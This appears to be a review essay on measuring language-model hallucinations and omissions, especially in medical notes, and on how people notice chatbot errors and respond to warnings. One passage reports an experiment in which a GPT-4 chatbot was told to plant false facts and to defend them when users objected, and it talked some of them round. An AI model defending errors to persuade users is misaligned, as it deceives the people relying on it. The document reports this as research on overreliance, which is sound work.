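### Who decides what was relevant

Sometimes the request makes an omission clear, as when a user asks for ten titles and gets eight. Xu and colleagues judge omissions by the type of task. A paraphrase should keep everything, while a summary should keep the "key details". Someone still has to decide which details are key.

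In medicine, that person is usually a clinician. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors read consultation transcripts sentence by sentence and mark an omission whenever the content of a clinically relevant sentence was missing from the note. The study of hospital discharge instructions uses an existing reference text instead. This makes the comparison more definite, but the rule doesn't count an omission if the reference text left out the same information. Even with a reference text, the researchers did not estimate how often either fault occurred, because they thought it too difficult to label errors reliably.

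Neither method yields a list that suits every reader, because a pharmacist and a physiotherapist need different information from the same note. Asgari and colleagues accept that the best omission rate depends on the context and on who will read the output.

A narrower test is whether the omission would lead the reader to a false conclusion. Asgari and colleagues use a similar test when they class an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The missing allergy is major because a doctor who knew about it would choose another drug, while leaving out a remark about the traffic is not an error.

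Xu and colleagues partly build this distinction into their categories. Their "factual inference error" includes leaving out key details in a way that misrepresents the facts, so they count a misleading omission as a departure from fact, while the dog's missing foe counts only as a departure from the input. The boundary is hard to apply, though, because leaving out a detail may mislead some readers but not others.

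Omissions are especially risky when the reader assumes that a document is complete. If a note doesn't mention allergies, the patient may have none, the doctor may not have asked, or the model may have dropped the answer. A reader who wrongly assumes the first will believe something false that the note never states. One set of instructions that Asgari and colleagues tested reduces this ambiguity by telling the model always to record whether the patient has drug allergies, and to include important negative findings such as "no fever".

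Invented statements also vary in severity. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. If a summary of a consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive the wrong care. Wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting will probably do much less harm. A score that only counts hallucinations gives these two errors equal weight.

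### Omissions and hallucinations in medical notes

Asgari and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They used GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, to write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. They did this in 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures, producing 450 notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it.

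| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, though the omission rate was only a little over twice the hallucination rate. The gap between the rates is smaller because omissions were divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts and hallucinations by the number in the notes, and the transcripts had almost four times as many. The transcript total also includes sentences that no doctor would want in a note, which lowers the omission rate further.

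The average note contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that monitored only hallucinations would miss most of the serious errors. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of the hallucinations were major, against 17% of the omissions. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients, which is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission but not when comparing the totals in a note.

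Their experiments also show that reducing one fault does not have to increase the other. Between two versions of the instructions, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. In another series, revised instructions eliminated all 61 major omissions, while the total number of hallucinations hardly changed, from four to three. Both faults increased when the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose from four to 25, and major omissions from 24 to 47.

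These improvements may be somewhat overstated, because the team repeatedly revised its instructions on the same 25 transcripts, and the best versions may work less well on new consultations. But *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports the same pattern in a different task, recommending treatment for stroke. Dividing the work among several cooperating model agents lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%.

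*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports much higher rates than Asgari and colleagues do. Reviewers checked summaries of 100 emergency visits for inaccuracies, hallucinations and clinically relevant omissions. Of GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained an inaccuracy, 42% a hallucination and 47% an omission, and 33% had none of these faults. Counting inaccuracies as hallucinations would give a rate between 42% and 52%, depending on how many summaries had both. Counting omissions as well would raise it to 67%.

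The 42% is a share of summaries, whereas Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a share of sentences. The 191 hallucinated sentences in their study could have affected as many as 191 of the 450 notes, which is also 42%. The two sets of documents may therefore have been about equally prone to hallucination. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates of 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences between models and tasks account for some of that range, but a reader can't tell how much without knowing what each study divided by.

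### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To score a long answer for both faults, an evaluator splits it into single claims and checks each against a reference. The evaluator also lists the facts a good answer needs, preferably before reading the answer, and marks which ones the answer covers.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The reference supports eight, contradicts one and neither confirms nor contradicts the last. The list of needed facts has 12 entries, and the answer covers six of them. Some of the eight supported claims must therefore be true but unnecessary, or repeat the same fact. Precision is the share of claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of needed facts that the answer covers:

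precision = 8/10 = 0.8

recall = 6/12 = 0.5

A measure called F1 combines the two and lies closer to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62

The same answer has a hallucination rate of 10% if only contradicted claims count and 20% if unsupported claims count too. The six missing facts don't affect either figure.

The table compares this answer with a shorter and a longer one, both also invented.

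| | Claims | Supported | Needed facts covered, of 12 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Original answer | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Long answer | 20 | 14 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The short answer has no hallucinations under either definition, but it leaves out three quarters of what the user needed. The long answer has the best F1 even though it contains six faulty claims instead of two. Which answer is better depends on the user. Someone exploring a new subject may prefer the long answer, while someone copying figures into a contract may prefer the short one. F1 weights precision and recall equally by definition, whether or not they matter equally for a particular task.

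The results also depend on how the evaluator splits the text. "The regulator approved the vaccine in 2019" could be one claim or two, that the regulator approved the vaccine and that it did so in 2019. If an evaluator splits each of the eight supported claims in two and leaves the faulty ones whole, precision rises from 0.80 to 0.89 (16 of 18) without any change to the answer. Some sentences contain nothing to check, and including them in the total would lower the error rate. ANAH, one of the collections that *Mycelium* describes, gives these sentences a separate "No Fact" label.

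Large tests often use a model both to split answers into claims and to check them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the factual statements from each answer and then label them true, false or unknown. It labelled all the statements from an answer together, because some made sense only in the context of others. The labels matched those of human reviewers in 91.5% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the subject. High agreement is easy to reach when most claims are true. If 90% of the claims were true, a model that labelled every claim true would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time.

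Li and colleagues also define hallucination more broadly than they count it. Their rates include only statements labelled false. A list of eight titles instead of ten need not contain any false statement, so its incompleteness can go uncounted. The untraceable book isn't counted either if GPT-4 labels it "unknown". Both are hallucinations in their taxonomy, but their published rates mostly measure contradicted claims.

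A detector trained to recognise omissions can find some of them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o plant errors of each type in correct outputs and trained models to identify them. On their test set, the largest model correctly labelled 67% of omissions, 83% of baseless additions and 63% of contradictions of the input, so omissions were not unusually hard to find in this test. But each faulty output contained one planted error, and the model had the source text, which made its task easier than judging an open-ended answer.

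### What the rate is a share of

Li and colleagues report two rates for each model. The micro hallucination rate is the share of false statements in each answer, averaged over all answers. The macro rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false statement. The model rankings can differ between the two rates. The macro rate tends to be higher for models that write long answers, because each additional claim is another chance to be wrong.

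For short questions with a single correct answer, the main complication is the treatment of abstentions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its error rate could be any of these:

- 20% of all questions (20 of 100);
- 25% of the questions it attempted (20 of 80);
- 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly (20 of 40).

The first figure is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one, so it matters most to someone already looking at an answer. The third measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one. It is useful for studying abstention but can be misleading as a general error rate. If the model learned the answers to 15 of the questions it used to decline, it would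 have 75 right, 20 wrong and 5 declined. It would be more useful and make the same number of errors, yet the third rate would rise from 50% to 80%.

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported for two OpenAI models show how much this matters in practice:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 77% | 21% |
| questions attempted | 79% | 57% |
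| questions not answered correctly | 97% | 25% |

GPT-5-mini is better by every measure, but the size of the improvement varies greatly. A writer could report that hallucinations fell by nearly three quarters using the first or third row, but by only a little over a quarter using the second.

### Rates in real conversations and for recent models

Tests such as SimpleQA use questions that researchers wrote or selected. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead examines how often chatbots hallucinate in ordinary use. Its dataset, AuthenHallu, consists of 400 English dialogues from a public collection of a million real conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. Each dialogue has two questions and two answers, and human annotators labelled all 800 answers.

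The annotators found hallucinations in 251 answers, or 31.4%. The rate for dialogues was higher, at 40.8%, because a dialogue counts if either of its answers contains a hallucination. Among the 251 answers, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and nine with the rest of the conversation. Counting only conflicts with facts would reduce the answer rate to 19.6%. Questions about mathematics and questions about dates and times had the highest rates, both 60%.

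AuthenHallu has no category for omissions, but it counts some answers that fail to supply what the user wanted as conflicts with the input. In one case, the user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug instead. Ren and colleagues label this a hallucination, although many people would call it an evasion or even a sensible refusal.

The 31.4% is a rough estimate. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 dialogues, and their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.591, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then labelled the other 200 alone. Ren and colleagues also left out toxic conversations and topics that mostly involved writing stories or code, so the sample doesn't represent everything people do with chatbots. All the conversations date from 2023, so the figure doesn't show how often current models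 err.

Automatic judges did poorly on this material. Ren and colleagues asked six openly available models to identify the hallucinated answers. The model that found the most missed 28%, and annotators had found no hallucination in nearly half of the answers it flagged. None of the six was a leading commercial model, and none had a search tool, but the result is a reason to be cautious about error rates based only on a model's judgement.

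OpenAI published figures for real traffic when it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two GPT-5 models with two older ones, all of which could search the web:

| | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
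| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column helps show whether a model became more accurate by offering less information. The share of incorrect claims was about a quarter lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, but gpt-5-main also made 13% fewer correct claims per answer. The share was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, with only 6% fewer correct claims, so brevity explains little of that improvement. The column does not measure recall, because an answer could make seven correct claims and still omit the one the user needed.

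Rates of this kind depend heavily on web access and the choice of questions, so a company could truthfully quote a low figure or a high one. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the rates for five models from the same period ranged from 0.6% to 5.7% across three sets of questions that call for long answers. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the rates for those five models and two others ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%. Every model had its highest rate, or tied for it, on the same question set, FActScore.

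More recent releases show why a single rate can't track progress. According to the newsletter writer Zieminski, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published with the model, reported that individual claims were about 23% more likely to be right than those of GPT-5.4. The chance of an answer containing any error improved by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 put more claims into each answer. For example, if a hypothetical answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it has a 40% chance of containing an error. If each claim's chance of being wrong falls by 23% but the answer makes three more claims, its chance of containing an error is still 40%.

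According to hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic measured factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", and the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

That trend did not continue in every later version. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without looking anything up. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are scored by correct answers or by wrong answers per question asked.

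## How people notice errors when nothing points them out

Researchers who calculate error rates check each answer against a reference and know they are looking for errors. Chatbot users are usually thinking about their task and have no reference open, so to notice an error they have to find something wrong in the text itself or remember something that conflicts with it.

### Clues in the answer

A wrong chatbot answer may show few signs of being wrong. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, includes a quiz question about who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. One chatbot answer correctly names Julia Morgan, the first woman admitted to the École des Beaux-Arts in Paris. The other names Giancarlo Fabbroni, an Italian immigrant who supposedly worked on the plans in secret and died penniless before the builders finished. A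 chatbot made up the Fabbroni story because the researchers asked it for a plausible wrong answer, but both answers read like encyclopedia entries.

Readers notice errors most directly when they already know the subject. A reader who has heard of Morgan can reject Fabbroni at once, just as Illingworth, who had co-written a paper, could reject an invented finding about it. Other readers can only judge whether the story is plausible. A secret architect sounds unlikely, but many true things do too, and Morgan's career was also unusual.

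A reader may also notice that an answer is incoherent. The answer about Fabbroni places him "in Wright's shadow" without having mentioned anyone called Wright. That unexplained reference should raise a doubt, though a chatbot can just as easily produce a false story that is coherent.

Finally, the reader can compare the answer with an earlier one. If a chatbot names two different architects for the same house, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the chatbot is right, because models repeat some errors consistently, as Kim and colleagues found.

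Fluency and confidence are poor clues to whether an answer is right. A feature of the text helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is more common in one group than in the other. A language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so both tend to be grammatical, detailed and assured. Blanchard and colleagues make the same point about fluency, confidence and rhetorical coherence. Readers who find assured answers more believable will believe more of both the right and the wrong ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

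### Students with a quiz chatbot

Pak and colleagues gave 196 students 30 hard multiple-choice questions like the one about Hearst Castle. Of these students, 76 answered alone. The other 120 first read an answer from a simulated chatbot, which was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine. The chatbot used a neutral tone with 68 students and a polite one with 52, adding phrases such as "with respect". After each question, the screen showed whether the student had chosen correctly, so the students soon had evidence that the chatbot made mistakes.

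| | No chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 39% | 68% | 69% |
| Agreed with a right answer, as published | – | 64% | 62% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer, as published | – | 25% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, A′ | – | 0.79 | 0.80 |

A′ is a measure related to d′ that runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination. Pak and colleagues conclude that politeness made students slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones and more cautious about accepting any answer.

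The two agreement rates are inconsistent with the test scores if they are, as they are supposed to be, shares of the 21 right answers and the nine wrong ones. The polite group could then have scored at most 67%, and only by choosing correctly every time it rejected a wrong answer. It scored 69%, while students working alone scored only 39%. The figures do fit together if the rates are shares of all 30 questions. Students would then have accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 67% of the polite one's, along with roughly 90% of the right answers from both. Recalculated from these averages, A′ is about 0.64 for the neutral group and 0.73 for the polite group. On this reading, the students were much worse at spotting errors than the published scores suggest, and politeness helped more.

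It is unclear why politeness would help. Students with the polite chatbot reported more mental effort, so they may have read its answers more closely, perhaps because the tone was unfamiliar. A friendlier style doesn't always help. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, report that people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warm. They also found that checking depended on the user, with some people always checking and others never doing so.

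### Experts and laypeople on medical answers

Few of the students knew the answers to the quiz. Experts should do better in their own subject, and Agarwal, Jin and colleagues tested this with health questions in *MEDHALU*. They told GPT-3.5 to answer 2,077 questions and to put a hallucination into about three quarters of the answers. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one then judged a sample of 500 answers. Each person had two hours for 50 answers. Three older language models did the same task.

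About 74% of the answers contained a hallucination, so a judge who flagged every answer would have been right that often. The table therefore averages the share of hallucinated answers that a judge flagged and the share of sound answers that the judge let pass. Flagging everything scores 50% on this measure, as does guessing.

| | HealthQA (questions written by medical experts) | MedicationQA (consumers' questions about drugs) | LiveQA (longer questions from the public) |
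|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 84% | 73% | 58% |
| Laypeople | 75% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 64% | 53% |

Experts beat laypeople on all three sets, but on LiveQA neither group did much better than chance. Judging from their published scores, laypeople missed about 40% of the hallucinated answers even on the easiest set, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the sound ones. GPT-4 did about as well as the laypeople overall, but that may not hold for newer models.

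The experts' lead came partly from looking things up. When Agarwal and colleagues asked how they had reached their judgements, the experts mentioned checking medical websites such as the NHS's as well as using their own knowledge. Everyone in the study had also been told to look for hallucinations, an instruction chatbot users seldom get.

Some of the "misses" may not have been mistakes. One question asks what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, and the answer is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." Agarwal and colleagues count this as a hallucination because it fails to answer the question, but a layperson could reasonably judge it true. They also report almost perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' accuracy of 59% to 81% on the three sets.

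Experts in other settings are also swayed by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

### Doubts that never arise and doubts that fade

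A reader who accepts a false answer may never have doubted it, or may have doubted it and accepted it anyway. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for this difference in brain activity. They showed 27 people a series of pictures, each for six seconds and followed by a one-sentence description shown one word at a time. Each person judged 120 sentences, half of which contained an error made by a small image-describing model.

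Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. The detailed results imply that they caught about 88% of the false sentences and wrongly rejected about 20% of the accurate ones. When participants caught an error, the false word had produced a stronger electrical response in the brain than accurate words did, beginning within about a tenth of a second. Missed errors did not produce this early response. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missed errors failed to trigger the brain's usual fact-checking process.

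That suggests many missed errors raise no doubt at all. But the results are averages over many words and can't show what happened in any one case. Participants had also just seen the picture, so some misses may have come from forgetting a detail. A chatbot user often has nothing like that to compare the answer with, so 84% is a poor guide to how many errors people catch in ordinary use.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded some doubts that did arise. They logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who worked with a GPT-4 chatbot on three kinds of task. Each task offered a different way to spot the planted errors:

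- ranking items for survival on the Moon or in a desert, where participants could use common sense;
- summarising a 700-word scientific article, where they could compare the summary with the article;
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, where they could search the web.

The chatbot gave a wrong ranking of the survival items, changed 11 facts from the article and supplied 20 false travel details. It was also told to defend its errors if a participant questioned them. Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by how much the false information affected each person's final work, then looked for habits associated with high or low scores.

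Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot in the trip task often pasted five or six long passages a minute without editing them. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three and sometimes revised the text afterwards. In the survival task, some heavy users went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read its answer once and worked through the ranking themselves. Some of the more independent participants began the article or trip task by reading the instructions and material before turning to the chatbot. One recalled having "a rough outline in my mind", which would have given them something to compare the answer with.

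Nine people in the survival task hesitated over the chatbot's answers and then accepted them. They paused for a long time, then typed and reworded follow-up questions. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" This was a good objection, since one of the planted explanations recommended matches on the Moon because oxygen was limited, and matches don't burn without oxygen. But these participants took their doubts to the chatbot, which had been instructed to defend its errors. One wrote afterwards that they had discussed their disagreement with it "and it convinced me".

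These habits were associated with overreliance but did not necessarily cause it. Participants were told to use the chatbot and had 15 minutes for each task, so pasting quickly was a sensible way to save time. Liu and colleagues inferred what people were thinking partly from mouse movements, supported by short written accounts from participants after each task. Their data help show how users miss errors, but don't establish how often users would catch them if free to work as they liked.

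### What people say they do

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. A little over half of the usable comments described judging the answer directly. Students mentioned answers that were illogical, inconsistent, unexpected, too long, too general or off topic. Some grew suspicious when an answer gave no sources. Two students said they couldn't identify hallucinations.

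The other comments described some form of checking. In seven in ten of these, students consulted another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, or ran the code that the chatbot had written. In the rest, they went back to the same model to repeat the question, request a source or ask how confident it was. This check is weaker because it brings in no independent information. One student who asked for sources received ones that did not exist. Others had found that the model changed its answer when they disagreed, even when they were wrong, so whether a chatbot changes or defends its answer is little evidence of whether the answer was correct.

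Some students thought the model searched a database for the closest match and invented an answer when it found none. A user who believes this might reasonably assume that a detailed answer came from a real record.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among the 187 who used chatbots, 82% knew about hallucinations. Asked whether they had experienced any, 68% said yes, 18% said no and 14% were unsure. As for verifying chatbot answers, 38% said they always did, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

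People don't always describe their own checking accurately. Some respondents said they verified everything but also admitted accepting summaries without question. A global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, found that 66% of employees relied on a model's output without verifying it. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their figures don't contradict each other, but the second suggests that the first may overstate how much people check.

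Self-reports have a more basic limit, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. Suppose three people each receive 20 false answers in a year. One notices ten, another notices one and the third notices none. Asked whether they have experienced hallucinations, the first two say yes and the third says no. The 68% in the survey is therefore the share of users who believed they had caught at least one error. One respondent recognised the problem: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Another, who had used the chatbot to summarise many texts, started to worry only after seeing an example in the survey.

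The students' list of warning signs has the same bias. They can describe the nonsense, contradictions and missing sources that helped them notice some errors, but not the errors they missed because the text read well. They could have missed most of the hallucinations they received, even if they were right about every one they remember.

### Invented citations in court

Other people can catch errors that a user missed. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions involving AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. According to an analysis by the company Vaquill, the list had 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. An earlier copy listed 1,455.

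A legal citation is one of the easier claims to check, because a lawyer can look up the case by name. But lawyers have submitted false citations, and courts in several jurisdictions have punished them for it. Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts held the lawyers professionally responsible for checking the citations and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

The total doesn't show how many lawyers read a false citation and found it convincing. Some may never have looked at it, and the list can also include people who represent themselves in court. The total is good evidence that invented citations get past professionals, but weaker evidence about whether professionals can recognise them.

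The list also includes only false citations that a court identified and recorded in a decision. Charlotin states that it doesn't cover the wider universe of fake citations. More cases could mean that more people are using AI or that judges and opposing lawyers are checking more often. Without the number of AI-assisted filings, nobody can turn the total into an error rate. Yin's audit of scientific papers avoided part of this problem by searching reference lists without waiting for complaints.

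### Noticing what is missing

A reader can doubt an invented citation, search for it or ask where it came from. If a medical note leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no phrase to search for, so the reader has to know what the note should contain and check whether it is there. A doctor can do this if they know the patient or expect every note to mention allergies. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually doesn't know what the answer should contain.

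*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial programs that write up medical consultations. Two of them produced notes of physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Anyone who knows that the doctor and patient spoke by phone can see that this is impossible. But if the program had instead left out a symptom the patient mentioned, the note could have looked normal.

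Readers can sometimes detect an omission from the rest of the text. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used for their tests, 32% of the facts they traced appeared in more than one place. If a program leaves a finding out of the examination section but the diagnosis still relies on it, a careful reader may notice the mismatch.

The main experiment tested language models as checkers. The models scored pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. Across eight ways of setting up the task, they gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Chance is 50%. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which turns a search for gaps into a series of yes-or-no checks. Even then, the more sensitive of two such methods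 found only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

The most direct evidence suggests that people don't share models' weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They conclude that the gap between the two is probably characteristic of models and not of reviewing in general. Physicians may do better because they already know what a note should contain. However, both detection rates could be low, so a doctor could still miss many errors of both kinds.

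Doctors notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than hallucinations. But these comments, like any self-report, include only what the physicians noticed.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 draft discharge notes that found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. For the omissions, the researchers looked at notes that the same doctors had written by hand, and 21 of 36 left out the same item as the draft. They take this to mean that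 the missing items were not very important. It could also mean that doctors who forget an item themselves are unlikely to notice when it is missing from a draft.

There is little direct evidence on how well people notice omissions, and what exists comes from small groups of clinicians. Pak and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all planted false statements, so their experiments can't show whether an ordinary user would notice something missing from an answer.

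## What a general warning that the chatbot can be wrong does

People miss many errors partly because they aren't looking for them, so an obvious remedy is to tell them that errors occur. A general warning is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, without any indication of where. ChatGPT shows one below the box where users type. Such a notice is easy to add and applies to every answer, but readers can't use it to tell which answers are wrong because it looks the same under all of them.

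### From warning to decision

In cooperative conversation, people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, according to research that Blanchard and colleagues cite. A warning is supposed to prompt the user to doubt the answer, check it against another source, find the error and make a better decision.

A warning can fail because the user doesn't take it in. People who see the same notice every day may learn to ignore it, which Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call alarm fatigue. Asking people whether a warning affected them is a poor way to find out whether it did. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short advisory texts, some with a disclaimer in one of several places and some without one. On a five-point scale, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.2 to 3.4 when there was one and at 3.1 when there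 wasn't.

A user who takes in the warning may doubt right and wrong answers equally, which moves the cutoff but leaves d′ unchanged. A warning can raise d′ only indirectly, by getting the user to read more closely, think harder or look something up. Someone who knows nothing about Hearst Castle may not be able to choose between Julia Morgan and the invented architect just by reading more closely.

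Some people also check answers out of habit, without any particular doubt. Users repeatedly described this habit in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), and one always rechecked final results because chatbots had made mistakes in calculus. A warning does little for people who already check out of habit, so any benefit has to come from people who otherwise wouldn't check.

### Ratings of true and false answers

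Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested whether a warning makes people doubt false answers in particular or all answers. For each of 54 general questions, they had GPT-3.5 write a genuine answer, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major one. In one set, the genuine answer gives a colour as white. The minor hallucination changes it to a "pale violet hue", and the major one changes it to neon green and adds that space agencies have closely guarded the secret.

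Each of the 419 participants read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw every answer with a notice that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating without warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
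| Average rating with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Errors caught without warning | – | 25% | 48% |
| Errors caught with warning | – | 32% | 57% |

An error counts as caught if the participant rated the answer 1 or 2. People who saw the warning gave lower ratings to both minor and major hallucinations, while their ratings of genuine answers hardly changed. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and minor hallucinations widened from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap for major hallucinations widened from 1.42 to 1.70. The warning therefore made people a little better at telling true answers from false ones, rather than just stricter with every answer.

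The improvement was small. The average participant caught about 4.4 of the 12 false answers without the warning and 5.3 with it. Even warned participants caught fewer than a third of the minor hallucinations.

Participants could also like, dislike or share an answer. Those who saw the warning disliked more of the false answers but no more of the genuine ones. The warning had no significant effect on liking or sharing. Across both groups, people liked 52% of the minor hallucinations and 34% of the major ones. They shared only 11% to 15% of each kind of answer, so a warning could not have reduced sharing by much.

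Everyone in the experiment had to rate the accuracy of each answer, so even the group without a warning had a reason to look for errors. This may have made the warning look less useful than it is. Other features of the experiment probably made it look more useful. Two thirds of the answers were false, and participants saw the warning right beside each answer. The session also lasted only about 15 minutes, too short for them to get used to the warning as a regular chatbot user might. The ratings measure only how much people doubted the answers, since nobody had to make a decision based on one.

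### Taking or rejecting advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether a warning affected decisions. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then switch. One group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

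The title overstates this result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true effect of the warning could be anything between a fall from 15.3% to about 8% and a rise to about 32%. The students also rejected most of the advice without being warned, so a warning could not have lowered their reliance much further. Kıyak and colleagues similarly suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already near a floor.

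A more basic limitation is that each case was deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was not a false answer that the students should have rejected. The trial tests whether a warning makes people less willing to change their minds, not whether it helps them recognise an error. The warning may have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

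Bo and colleagues used questions with definite answers. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong about half the time. One group saw the advice as it was, and the other three saw it in a modified form:

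- with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information";
- with highlighting on the words about which the model was least certain;
- as an "implicit answer", which argued for a conclusion without stating it.

The table shows results for logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last row gives d′, calculated from these percentages by counting rejection of wrong advice as a hit and rejection of right advice as a false alarm.

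| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
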